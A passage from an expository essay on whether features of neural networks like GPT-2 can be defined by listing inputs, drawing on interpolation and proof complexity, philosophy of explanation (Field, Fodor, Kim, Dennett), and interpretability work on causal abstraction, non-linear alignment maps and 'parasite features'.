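The proof in the example works directly from the conditions. Mathematicians usually shorten a proof by proving a lemma once and using it several times. Logicians call the step that applies a lemma a *cut*, and a proof without such steps *cut-free*. Any proof in ordinary first-order logic has a cut-free version, but that version may be much longer.

*Making proofs without Modus Ponens* explains where the extra length comes from. Suppose we have proved a lemma A, and B and C each follow from it. To prove "B and C" without the lemma, we have to prove A twice. If a theorem uses its last lemma twice, and each of 30 lemmas uses the one before it twice, then a proof without lemmas repeats the argument for the first one about a billion times.

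The extracted definition's length is proportional to that of the whole cut-free proof, including its repetitions. The definition may therefore be huge compared with the conditions we started from.

There may be no efficient way to extract a short definition from the proof with lemmas instead. Akbar Tabatabai (2025) explains in *Proof Complexity and Feasible Interpolation* that an efficient method exists for proofs without lemmas, or *cuts*, in a standard proof system. No such method exists for proofs with cuts unless small circuits can break the *Diffie–Hellman key exchange*, which lets two people agree on a secret key by exchanging messages in public.

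In a small example, two people publicly choose the prime 23 and the base 5, and keep only remainders after division by 23. One person secretly picks 6 and sends 5⁶, which leaves 8. The other secretly picks 15 and sends 5¹⁵, which leaves 19. The first computes 19⁶ and the second computes 8¹⁵, and both get the key 2.

The public numbers define the key implicitly, as the number K for which some exponent e satisfies 5ᵉ = 8 and 19ᵉ = K. A short proof shows that there is only one such K. Since 19 = 5¹⁵, any suitable e gives 19ᵉ = (5ᵉ)¹⁵ = 8¹⁵. An explicit definition would give the key in terms of the public numbers alone. For primes with hundreds of digits, a short explicit definition would amount to a small circuit that breaks the scheme. If no such circuit exists, the key has no short explicit definition, even though there is a short proof that the implicit definition determines it uniquely.

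### Whether a short explicit definition always exists

The formula that the extraction produces is an *interpolant*. If A implies B, an interpolant is a formula that follows from A, implies B, and uses only symbols that A and B share. In logic with only true-or-false variables, the simplest way to find one is to take A and try both values of every variable that B doesn't contain. For example, suppose A is "if p then q, and if q then r", and B doesn't contain q. With q false, A reduces to "not p". With q true, it reduces to "r". Joining these with "or" gives the interpolant "not p, or r". Removing n variables in this way requires 2ⁿ cases.

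Nobody knows whether much shorter interpolants always exist. The logician Daniele Mundici proved that if their size never had to grow faster than a polynomial in the size of A and B, then a large class of apparently hard problems would have small circuits. One of them is the problem from the previous section, whether a number N has a prime factor below k. The proof for this case is as follows:

1. Let A say that y is a list of the prime factors of N and that one of them is below k. Let B say that z is a list of the prime factors of N and that none of them is below k.
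2. A and B can't both be true of the same N and k, so A implies "not B".
3. These two formulas share only the symbols for N and k, so an interpolant can't mention y or z.
4. The interpolant is true whenever the answer is yes and false whenever it is no. It therefore decides the question without a list of factors.

If interpolants were always short, there would be a small circuit of this kind for numbers of each length, and we could factor N by running it with different values of k. The same argument works for every problem whose "yes" and "no" answers both have certificates that a computer can check quickly. Short interpolants would therefore imply NP ∩ coNP ⊆ P/poly, which *The Size of Interpolants in Modal Logics* (2025) describes as unlikely. Koopmann and colleagues also show that finding interpolants and finding explicit definitions are equally hard, up to a polynomial amount of work.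 So if the inclusion is false, some implicit definitions have no explicit equivalent of reasonable length.

This is expected but unproven, and proving it would be very hard. If P were equal to NP, short interpolants would always exist, so a proof that some interpolants must be long would also prove that P is not equal to NP.

ten Cate and Comer report that in first-order logic, no computable function of the length of A and B bounds the length of the shortest interpolant. For a single finite network, we can avoid this problem by replacing "for every neuron" with a long "and" over the neurons, and "there is a neuron" with a long "or", a translation that Akbar Tabatabai sets out in general. This leaves only true-or-false variables, so the enumeration above gives an exponential limit. That limit doesn't apply to a definition that has to hold for an infinite family of networks.

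### Describing a whole structure

In the proof of the automorphism theorem, the formula for a set began by describing the entire structure, with one variable for each of its n elements. Pikhurko and Verbitsky (2005), in *Descriptive Complexity of Finite Structures*, investigate how much simpler such a description can be. They measure a formula's depth rather than its length. The obvious description has depth n. They prove that every structure has a formula of depth less than

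(1 − 1/(2k))n + k² − k + 4

that distinguishes it from all other structures of the same size, apart from exact copies. Here k is the largest number of elements that a basic relation connects.

For the toy layer with unnamed neurons, the elements are 2 neurons, 256 values and 65,536 states, so n is 65,794. The relation "state s has value v at neuron n" connects three elements, so k is 3. The bound reduces the depth from 65,794 to 54,838, or by about 17%.

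If the formula must also exclude structures of other sizes, some structures need a depth of n + 1. One example is a set of n points that are all connected to one another, because the formula can only distinguish it from such sets of other sizes by counting the points. The bound above applies again when no two elements can be swapped without changing the structure, but some of these structures still need a depth of at least n/4.

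Many structures are much easier to describe. By the game argument in the previous section, a depth of nine is enough to distinguish a line of 256 points from every line of a different length. But low depth doesn't guarantee a short formula. A single binary relation on 256 elements can have 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ patterns. Even if we treat patterns that differ only in the order of the elements as the same, the counting bound implies that most need about 63,850 bits.

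### How length depends on the vocabulary

In the toy layer, if the vocabulary has a name for every value, we can write "x = 192". If it has only "less than", we can use the formula B₂₅₂(x), which is true when exactly 252 values are less than x. Written out in the obvious way, this formula contains 31,626 clauses just to ensure that those 252 values are all different.

The length of a definition also depends on which logical symbols it can use. Suppose we want a formula that is true of every graph containing k vertices that are all connected to one another, and false of every graph whose vertices we can colour with fewer than k colours so that neighbours always differ. Akbar Tabatabai cites a theorem by Razborov and by Alon and Boppana that, for suitable choices of k and the number of colours, the size of a circuit that does this using "and" and "or" but not "not" must grow exponentially in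 a power of the number of vertices. With "not", polynomial size is enough.

Formulas can be even shorter if they can quantify over sets of elements. *Succinctness of Order-Invariant Logics on Structures* considers a class of tree-like structures on which this doesn't make any new properties definable. But the paper's translation of such formulas into ordinary first-order logic can make their length grow exponentially several times over, and the paper proves that this translation is essentially the best possible.

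For general programming languages, the *invariance theorem* limits these differences: the lengths of an object's shortest descriptions in any two such languages differ by at most a constant c, which doesn't depend on the object. This is because we can translate a description from one language into the other by putting an interpreter in front of it, and the same interpreter works for every object. The theorem is useful for infinite families of objects, because c becomes negligible as descriptions get longer, but for a single feature of a single network, c can be larger than the rest of the description.

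A defender of enumeration can exploit this by adding a keyword, FRENCH, to an ordinary programming language and having it stand for a complete list of the states with the French feature. The feature now has a one-word definition. The invariance theorem still holds, but c is huge because an interpreter for the new language has to contain the list. The counting bound also holds, since it limits how many sets have short definitions but not which ones.

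The natural remedy is to choose a starting language and count the definitions of any new symbols as part of a definition's length. A definition that uses FRENCH is then as long as the list. But we have to choose the starting language without looking at the feature, or someone could build the keyword into that language.

Counting this way also changes the length of definitions that use the network. If we define 10,000 features as directions in GPT-2, we need to write down the weights only once, which comes to about 200,000 bits per feature, plus 12,304 for each direction and threshold. If the starting language already includes GPT-2, each feature takes only the 12,304 bits. Leaving out the weights is fair for someone who is studying GPT-2 and has a copy of it, but not for someone who wants to know what GPT-2 is doing, because the definitions would then rely on the network they are supposed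 to explain.

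## What makes a definition informative

A definition can pick out the right inputs, be far shorter than a table of them, and still be uninformative. For example, someone who already has the network and the direction learns nothing from the definition "run the network, read off a, and check whether W·a > t". Philosophers met the same problem decades ago with definitions of valence, truth and pain. Most of them criticized definitions that merely list cases, though such lists are easier to defend in interpretability.

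### Two, four or twenty features

Suppose a network sorts pictures into red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes, and we have twenty pictures, five of each type. At one layer, the activation state for each picture is roughly cC + sS, where C and S are directions, c is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and s is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. Pictures of the same type have slightly different states, because the states also reflect details such as a furry or translucent surface.

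We can describe this layer in three ways:

- It has two features, colour and shape, and every picture has a value for both.
- It has four features, one for each type. The direction is C + S for red cubes, C − S for red eggs, −C + S for blue cubes and −C − S for blue eggs.
- It has twenty features, one for each picture, and each direction is simply that picture's state.

All three descriptions give the right type for all twenty pictures. They lie on a spectrum from memorised inputs, through case analysis, to *computational primitives*, which are the variables of the algorithm the network carries out.

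Colour and shape seem more informative because they extend to new cases. If nobody has shown the network a red cube, we can still predict its state by adding the states for a red egg and a blue cube and subtracting the state for a blue egg:

(C − S) + (−C + S) − (−C − S) = C + S.

The four-feature description has no direction for red cubes until someone observes one. The twenty-feature description offers nothing for a twenty-first picture.

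A defender of lists can reply that we don't know whether the network works this way. If furriness counts as evidence for a blue egg and translucence for a blue cube, the states for the four types may not lie in a single plane, in which case four directions fit them better than two. There may not even be a unique algorithm to find. Researchers have confidently identified computational primitives only in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks.

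Case analysis also helps people find out how a network could fail. Software testers divide inputs into classes that they expect a program to treat alike, and then test each class. If the network treats all red eggs alike, and does the same for each of the other three types, a tester can examine four cases instead of every possible picture.

A list of memorised inputs is sometimes the right level of description. A language model that can give celebrities' birthdays has presumably memorised them, since no rule connects a name with a date. Researchers have also checked that a proposed program matches a small modular-addition network on every possible input. Any program that does this reproduces the network's behaviour, however inelegant it is, so a full enumeration is a valid explanation of that behaviour, although it is at the far end of the spectrum.

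This defence doesn't make the three descriptions equally good, and an automated method can end up with a worse one. Sparse autoencoders favour descriptions in which few features are active at once. The colour and shape description needs two active features for every picture, while the longer lists need only one, so a wide enough autoencoder may drift towards one feature per picture. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reports that scoring autoencoders by description length instead of sparsity avoids such unwanted splitting. If each direction is stored as 768 16-bit numbers, two directions take 24,576 bits, four take 49,152 and twenty take 245,760. By this measure, the longer lists are better only if they remove enough error to justify the extra bits.

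### A list of valences

Chemists assign each element a *valence*, a whole number that indicates in what proportions it combines with other elements. Hartry Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, imagines a nineteenth-century chemist defining it as follows:

The valence of potassium is +1, the valence of sulphur is −2, and so on for all the other elements.

This definition has one clause for each element, and its extension is correct. Field argues that it would have explained nothing, because chemists wanted to know which properties of an atom determine its valence. Early in the twentieth century, physicists found that valence depends on an atom's outer electrons. Potassium has one, which it easily gives up, and sulphur is two short of a full outer shell. Field argues that if every attempt to explain valence physically had failed, scientists would eventually have had to abandon either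 valence or the view that physical facts explain chemical ones, even if they had a complete list of valences.

Field was ultimately criticizing the logician Alfred Tarski's definition of truth, which relies on a list of what each name denotes ("France" denotes France, "Germany" denotes Germany, and so on). Field remarks that by this standard, witchcraft would be compatible with physics as long as witches cast only finitely many spells, because we could define "cast a spell on" by listing every witch with her victim. Field presents this use of the finiteness argument as an absurdity.

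Field grants that such lists have a use. The list of valences lets us remove the word "valence" from many sentences without changing whether they are true. But it must be revised whenever someone discovers or synthesises an element. A list of what names denote can't handle counterfactuals such as "if 'Germany' had been the name of France, …". And with separate lists for English and German, we can't say that one word denotes different things in different languages. Lists of activation states have the same weaknesses when we meet a new input, ask what would happen if a state were different, or compare two networks.

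A definition that includes a list can still be informative if it also includes a rule. Chemists apply "valence" to groups of atoms too, and Field describes how one could calculate a group's valence from the valences of its elements and the way they fit together. That rule would still work if a new element were discovered, even if we still list the valences of the elements themselves.

Field could not state exactly what a definition must provide beyond the right extension. Requiring the same meaning is too strict, since "has one outer electron to give up" doesn't mean the same as "has valence +1". Field knew of no clear standard between having the same extension and having the same meaning, so he relied on what he called a rough but useful concept of reduction.

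Hoffmann's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* reports that Donald Davidson and John McDowell rejected Field's objection. They argued that reference is only a theoretical device, so once we know how it helps to characterise more basic notions, there is nothing further to explain. Hoffmann disagrees, because a concept that explains other things can itself need explaining. Physicists use atoms to explain the properties of larger objects, and smaller particles to explain the properties of atoms. Field later dropped the objection when he came to hold a deflationary theory of truth, on which truth has no underlying nature to discover. The valence example doesn't depend on any theory of truth, so it still shows that a list can have the right extension without explaining anything.

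Most researchers look for features because they want to find out what *French* is in the network. Someone could give up that aim, take Davidson and McDowell's line about features, and treat *French* only as a way to predict the network's outputs. A list of states would then be good enough if the predictions were correct.

### Kinds joined by "or"

A related dispute concerns whether properties joined by "or" are scientifically useful. In the standard example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, pain might be realised by brain states in mammals, electronic states in a suitably programmed computer, and states of green slime in extraterrestrials. Pain is then not identical to any one of these. A reductionist can answer that pain is the property of being in the brain state, or the electronic state, or the slime state. This answer, which Jaworski calls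 the Disjunctive Move in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move*, is an enumerative definition of pain.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* divides criticisms of the move into those based on laws and those based on metaphysics. Jerry Fodor made the best-known argument about laws in 1974. Economists have laws about money, but a physical description of everything that serves as money would have to include coins, banknotes, signed cheques and strings of shells. No physical law covers that assortment, so in Fodor's view it isn't a *kind*, the sort of category that scientific laws are about. He concluded that economics and psychology have their own kinds, which physics can't replace.

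Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, agrees that such assortments aren't kinds, but uses the point against psychology. The word "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade examined so far was green jadeite, that is no evidence that nephrite is green. If the physical states that realise pain are as different as the two minerals, observations of pain in one species are no evidence about pain in another. Psychological kinds would then be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds".

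Philosophers have not settled this question. *Emergence Unscathed* defends psychological kinds against Kim, while Jaworski finds that the usual arguments against the Disjunctive Move are often inadequate.

The same disagreement applies to features. Suppose the states that a network produces for French texts have nothing in common that we can express in terms of its activations. On Kim's view, *French* is then several features under one name, or none, while on Fodor's it can still be a good category for a theory of language. But neither view would count the list of states as an informative definition, because what we learn about some states on the list doesn't apply to the others. A direction with a threshold is more informative if the states on one side of the threshold resemble one another in other ways, for instance in what the network does next.

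### Beating the bitmap

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposes a more exact test. A pattern is real if some description of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of it, is shorter than a *bitmap*, which lists the data element by element. Dennett's examples are pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, which produces five black bars, and some pictures contain random errors. A bitmap gives the colour of every dot, so it takes 900 bits for any of these pictures, and would take the same for one with no pattern.

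The finiteness argument guarantees only that a table with one bit for each activation state can define the feature. Such a table exists for every set of states, so its existence is no evidence that a particular set has a pattern.

A pattern can pass the test despite exceptions. If nine dots are wrong, we can describe the bars and then list the nine positions, at ten bits each. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 positions takes 2,250 bits, far more than the bitmap takes. But we can number all the possible sets of 225 exceptions and send only the number of the right set, which takes about 725 bits. That is fewer than the bitmap takes, so the bars are still a real pattern. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, no code saves anything on average, and Dennett counts the pattern as gone.

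Dennett also considers cheating by giving each picture a name and sending only the name. A single letter is enough for the six pictures in his illustration, but a general system needs a name for every possible picture, and the longest of those names would need 900 bits. The keyword FRENCH from the previous section fails for the same reason.

The test is too easy for rare features to pass. A list of any six states of the toy layer passes it, only because most states are not on the list. A fairer test would compare a definition's length with that of the best code for arbitrary sets of six states, which takes about 87 bits. The inequality x + y > 400 passes this stricter test at 56 bits, but a plain list of its six states fails at 96 bits.

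Even a genuine pattern or a short definition may be of no interest. Physicists take centres of gravity seriously because they help to represent real forces. Dennett contrasts them with "Dennett's lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he has ever lost. Its definition is short and as precise as that of a centre of gravity, but scientists have no use for it.

### Explanation as more than compression

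*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them, but that compression alone doesn't make an explanation good. For example, a zip file is shorter than the original document, but reading it doesn't help anyone understand the document.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list further virtues and apply them to what they call the *straightforward explanation* of a network's output, a record of every step in the calculation. This explanation has many of the virtues, since it is accurate, precise, consistent and open to refutation, and it gives the causes of the output step by step. But it doesn't compress the weights, unify different inputs or appeal to any general principle. They conclude that it is a valid explanation but not a good one.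 The virtues they consider most important are simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that wasn't available when someone devised the explanation) and being hard to vary.

They take the last of these from the physicist David Deutsch, and make it precise with a score,

log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises the score.

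In the toy layer, suppose we have checked every state except (224, 192). If we delete this state from the list of six, the list gets shorter and still fits everything we have observed, so its score goes up. We can't improve the rule "x + y > 400" this way. Raising the threshold to 420 excludes (224, 192), but also (192, 224) and (208, 208), which we know belong to the feature. Adding "except for (224, 192)" makes the rule longer without improving its fit. The rule is harder to vary than the list because each part of it affects many states.

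Their formula for another virtue, *co-explanation*, is less helpful here. It is meant to measure how much better an explanation accounts for observations together than one at a time, by comparing their joint probability with the product of their separate probabilities. A complete table and a correct rule both give every observation a probability of 1, so both score log(1/1) = 0. The formula therefore can't distinguish an exactly correct rule that unifies the cases from an exactly correct list that doesn't. Distinguishing them requires comparing their length or their accuracy on new data.

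### What implicit definitions add

An implicit definition can be more informative than the explicit one that replaces it. Andréka and Németi say that an implicit definition of a relation R gives the properties that "make R what it is", whereas an explicit one shows how to construct R. For the even numbers up to 100, the rule "start with 0 and take every second number" is shorter than the list, and is also what someone would say if asked what those numbers are.

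Another of their examples is the factorial function, which multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n. Two conditions define it implicitly: the factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of n + 1 is n + 1 times the factorial of n. By Beth's theorem, it also has an explicit definition in terms of addition and multiplication. The usual one encodes the list of factorials up to n as a pair of large numbers and describes how to decode the pair. A reader who saw only that formula would have trouble recognising the function.

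These definitions are informative because they relate the members of the set to one another in ways that hold beyond the cases we have listed, not because they are implicit. "P contains 0, 2, 4, …, 100 and nothing else" is also an implicit definition, since only one set satisfies it, but it is no more informative than the list. An explicit definition can also relate the members in this way if the vocabulary allows it. With addition, for example, the even numbers are those of the form y + y.

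The conditions that define a feature might describe its role in the network: which inputs produce it, which other features it depends on, and what it changes downstream. A list of the states that meet those conditions would have the same extension but would not describe that role.

### Three definitions of one feature

Suppose that in GPT-2 a certain direction W and threshold t pick out exactly the full-length texts that contain the word *the*. We then have three definitions of the same set of inputs: a complete table, the instruction to run the network and check whether W·a > t, and the phrase "the text contains the word the". They compare as follows:

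| Criterion | Table | "Run the network" | Short phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | About 10⁴⁸¹⁴ bits | About 2 billion bits | 240 bits |
| Prediction on unseen inputs | None, unless someone has already filled in the row | Always right, but only after running the network | Right without running the network |
| Guidance for interventions | Shows which inputs have the feature | Shows which internal numbers to change | Shows which words to change in the text |
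| Intelligibility to a person | None | Very little | High |

(The 240 bits assume a reader who knows English, since length depends on the vocabulary.)

The short phrase is better on three of the four criteria, but only because we assumed that it fits the feature exactly. Real features seldom match a phrase exactly. If the direction also responds to a few texts with *thee* or *thy*, the phrase gives wrong answers for those texts, while "run the network" still gives right ones. Running the network is therefore better for predicting its behaviour on a particular text, given a computer, but the phrase, even with its errors, is more useful to someone who wants to know what to expect before choosing a text.

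This also explains an oddity in how Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess the record of a calculation. They rate it as unfruitful because it makes no novel predictions, which is true of a record for one input. But their formula measures fruitfulness as the probability an explanation gives to new data, and the instruction to run the network always gives the correct result a probability of 1. To exclude that instruction, we have to require that a prediction take less computation than producing the result it predicts.

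Guidance for interventions can point the other way from intelligibility. Suppose we want to remove the feature inside the network without touching the text. The phrase doesn't help, because it contains no information about activations. The definition with W and t gives the smallest change that brings the state down to the threshold, which is to subtract

((W·a − t)/(W·W)) × W

from a. If W·a is 5, t is 3 and W·W is 4, we subtract half of W, and W·a falls to 3. Whether this has the desired effect on the output is a separate question, and the definition doesn't answer it.

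A shorter definition can also be harder to understand. An expert programmer might shorten a rule by a few bits with a trick that nobody else can follow. The two-feature description of the eggs and cubes is more compact than the four-feature one, but someone checking for failures may find four named cases easier to work with.

The definitions also differ in whether the network can misrepresent the feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, hold that a state represents a property only if it could also misrepresent it. That is impossible if the feature is defined as whatever makes W·a exceed t, but if it is defined as the text containing *the*, W·a could wrongly exceed t on a text that has *thee* instead. Finding the network's errors therefore requires a definition that doesn't refer to the network.

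The informative part of this example would be the discovery that the phrase and the direction pick out the same texts. We can check a text for *the* without knowing anything about GPT-2 and compute W·a without being able to read, so their agreement is a fact about the network that could easily have been false. If we instead list the states that texts with *the* produce, we make no such discovery, because we used the word to compile the list. A phrase can also leave out how the network recognises a feature. For example, "the text is in French" doesn't specify whether the network uses accents, common words or grammar.

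### Informative for whom

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on which concepts the person receiving it already has and what that person wants to do. Someone making crude changes to a model needs less precision than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is no such thing as interpreting a neural network, "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that how we measure precision is also a choice.

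For some purposes, enumeration can be the best method. To prove a lower limit on how often a network is right, we can run it on every input and count the correct answers, which gives the exact figure but takes the most computation. Compact Proofs uses an explanation of the network to prove a limit with less computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour this approach because it measures the quality of an explanation by how tight the limit is and how much computation the proof takes. The best balance between the two depends on how much a loose limit would matter, and for a small network in a critical system, the best choice may be the brute-force count.

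An explanation must meet stricter conditions for a person to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and shouldn't grow at all with the number of inputs. The table fails the second condition because it grows with the number of inputs, and "run the network" fails the first because it contains every weight.

So how informative a definition is depends on what someone knows and wants to do, but once those are fixed, it is a matter of fact which definitions help. Dennett's patterns are similar. The bars in the picture are there whether or not anybody notices them, but whether two pictures with different errors count as the same pattern depends on our interests.

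The finiteness argument proves that a list exists for every feature, but for a network the size of GPT-2, most of those lists are too long for anyone ever to write down, so nobody could use them to look up answers. Even if whether a list is informative depends on its purpose, a defender of the argument can't cite lookup to show that every list is informative for some purpose.

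## Whether causal tests rule out definitions by enumeration

An interchange intervention tests whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts, not just whether a feature picks out the right inputs. The idle third neuron of the adding network failed this test, although it tracked a + b perfectly. Whether a feature defined by listing random inputs also fails depends on how freely we may choose the alignment map.

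### Reading an algorithm into a network

Philosophers have faced a version of this problem in deciding when a physical system implements an algorithm. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), early accounts required only that some mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's states preserve the transitions between them, but *triviality arguments* convinced many philosophers that such mappings are too easy to find. Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as a stricter criterion. Intervening on the system and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

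One of their examples is a small network whose algorithm has a variable for whether x₁ = x₂. Two hidden neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These values are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so we can read the variable by comparing them. No other variable uses those two neurons.

When variables share neurons, we first need a reversible function φ that translates the layer's state into new coordinates, where each variable has its own. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) calls φ an "alignment map". The definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be reversible but doesn't limit its complexity, so φ can leave the state unchanged, rotate it, or scramble it in any way that we can undo.

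### Any algorithm fits any network that solves the task

Sutter and colleagues prove a theorem that rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable. This is true of texts, and of images with a fixed size and colour depth.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output is the network's clear first choice for at least one state.
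4. The network is deep and wide enough to carry out the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the same task, there is a φ with which the network passes every interchange test.

The theorem covers algorithms that contain arbitrary lists. Suppose a network correctly outputs "yes" for pictures 1 and 2 and "no" for pictures 3 and 4. The list {1, 3} has nothing to do with this task, but an algorithm can set a variable S to record whether the picture is on it. The algorithm then checks S against the list and gives the right output if S is correct and the wrong output otherwise. Without interventions, S is always correct, so the algorithm solves the task, but S is still a cause of the output. If the base is picture 1 and the source is picture 2, the swap sets S to "not on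 the list", which is wrong for picture 1, so the algorithm outputs "no".

We can make the network pass the tests for S as follows:

1. Let φ translate the state for picture 1 into the pair (1, 1), the state for picture 2 into (2, 2), and so on. We read S from the first coordinate, which means "on the list" if it comes from picture 1 or 3.
2. Swapping the first coordinate from picture 2 into picture 1 gives (2, 1). No picture produces this pair, so we can still choose which state it translates back to.
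3. The algorithm answers "no" here. We therefore choose a state that no picture produces and for which the network answers "no".
4. We do the same for the other eleven mixed pairs, using a new state each time.

The network now gives the predicted answer for all sixteen combinations of base and source. This φ is a lookup table. We worked out each answer from the algorithm and wrote it into the table, and the network only needed to have enough states for each answer.

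The general proof works the same way, one layer at a time. Each coordinate needs a different value for every state that can arise. The inputs are countable, so these states are too, and there are more than enough real numbers to give each state its own value. The proof also needs unused states for each output. Networks are continuous, so if one state clearly gives "no", a whole region around it does too. That region contains uncountably many states, and there are only countably many swaps, so some states always remain unused. The table therefore depends on discrete inputs to keep its entries countable and on real-valued activations to provide enough unused states.

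### Experiments with more and more powerful maps

The theorem shows that a suitable φ exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: the identity, linear maps that preserve lengths and angles, and non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks. They scored each map by its interchange intervention accuracy on test cases not used in training.

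In one task, the network received four vectors and had to decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that computes the two equalities separately fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that those variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested where the variables were. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. Such networks don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this result.

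A second task had a more revealing control. Two algorithms compute the same function:

- (A and B) or (B and C)
- B and (A or C)

The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, so they knew which algorithm was correct for each. With linear maps, the correct algorithm scored nearly perfectly from the second layer, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly in both networks.

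They also tested language models from the Pythia family. A typical text introduces Juana and Kristi and then stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which couldn't do the task. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size, and somewhat worse for the two smallest models after full training.

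The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect alignment throughout training, even when the model's weights were still random. As training went on, maps with one or two layers also became sufficient. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

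Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Networks may encode some variables non-linearly, so a test that allows only linear maps can miss them. If we allow every map, the test excludes almost nothing, and there is no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy. In the Pythia models, the complexity needed was still informative, since simpler maps worked once a model had learned the task.

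### New names and new lists

The table in the proof must contain the right answer for every swap, but a map trained on some swaps may fail on others. In the vector task, for example, one proposed algorithm stored the whole first vector as its variable, and non-linear maps scored only about 50% on it. Maps trained on 1.28 million examples scored below 55% even on those examples. Maps trained on only 1,000 scored above 99% on their training examples, so they had enough capacity to memorise a small table but not a large one.

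The language-model experiments used different texts for training and testing, but the same names could appear in both. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still gave perfect alignment, and linear maps did reasonably well. Testing on new names distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

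This requirement also excludes arbitrary lists. If we toss coins to decide which texts are on a list, knowing the results for some texts doesn't help us guess whether another is on it. No trained map, however complex, can then be expected to read S for new texts better than chance. The earlier criterion of prediction on unseen inputs therefore excludes these lists, which the interchange test alone could not do.

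But requiring maps to work on new inputs doesn't exclude every wrong algorithm. In the experiment with A, B and C, the wrong algorithm still passed this test. It follows a simple rule, which a map can learn and apply to new cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that questions about which mappings to admit are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. The experiment suggests that generalisation is necessary but can't determine which of two rules a network follows.

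### Linear maps can also mislead

The simplest way to exclude lookup tables is to allow only linear maps, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites the weakness of more flexible alignments as a reason for this restriction. A linear map on GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual vector has 589,824 entries, or about 9.4 million bits at 16 bits per entry. By the counting argument for description length, that is far too few bits to encode most lists of inputs.

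However, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can pass interchange tests by joining two unrelated parts of a network. The paper's thought experiment adds a neuron to a language model that correctly makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. The neuron records whether the subject is male or female, but it has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before.

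Let g be the value of this neuron, −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". Let n be the model's value for grammatical number, which produces a singular verb when negative and a plural verb when positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. Now use the coordinates u = g + n and v = g − n, which are the old ones turned through 45 degrees and rescaled:

- For "the man", u = −3 and v = −1.
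- For "the woman", u = 1 and v = 3.
- Putting the woman's u into the man's state gives u = 1 and v = −1.
- Translating back gives g = 0 and n = 1, so the model now produces a plural verb.

The map carried the difference in g over into n, so the model appears to use the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are". The model itself has no such connection. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. They prove that an invertible linear map can make the connection whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, even when the two directions are unrelated. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

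They then found parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, the map made a subject's gender control whether the verb was plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, it appeared to find the carried digit in two-digit addition. For 27 + 64, a successful swap removes the carried 1 and changes the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers had seriously proposed the carry feature, unlike the gender one.

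To test whether Llama needs these two coordinates for addition, the researchers removed them. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so the result is strong evidence against the feature but not proof.

They also moved states around the two-coordinate plane and recorded the outputs. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the original inputs already lay in the regions that gave the corresponding outputs. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. Both checks use information that the interchange score leaves out. Restricting the map therefore excludes arbitrary tables, but excluding false features that are simple enough to fit requires further tests.

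### Do different texts have different states?

The 2025 theorem requires every input to have its own state. Individual operations in a transformer can lose information without two texts ever ending up in the same state. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in an idealised transformer with real-valued weights, different texts almost surely have different vectors at the final token position.

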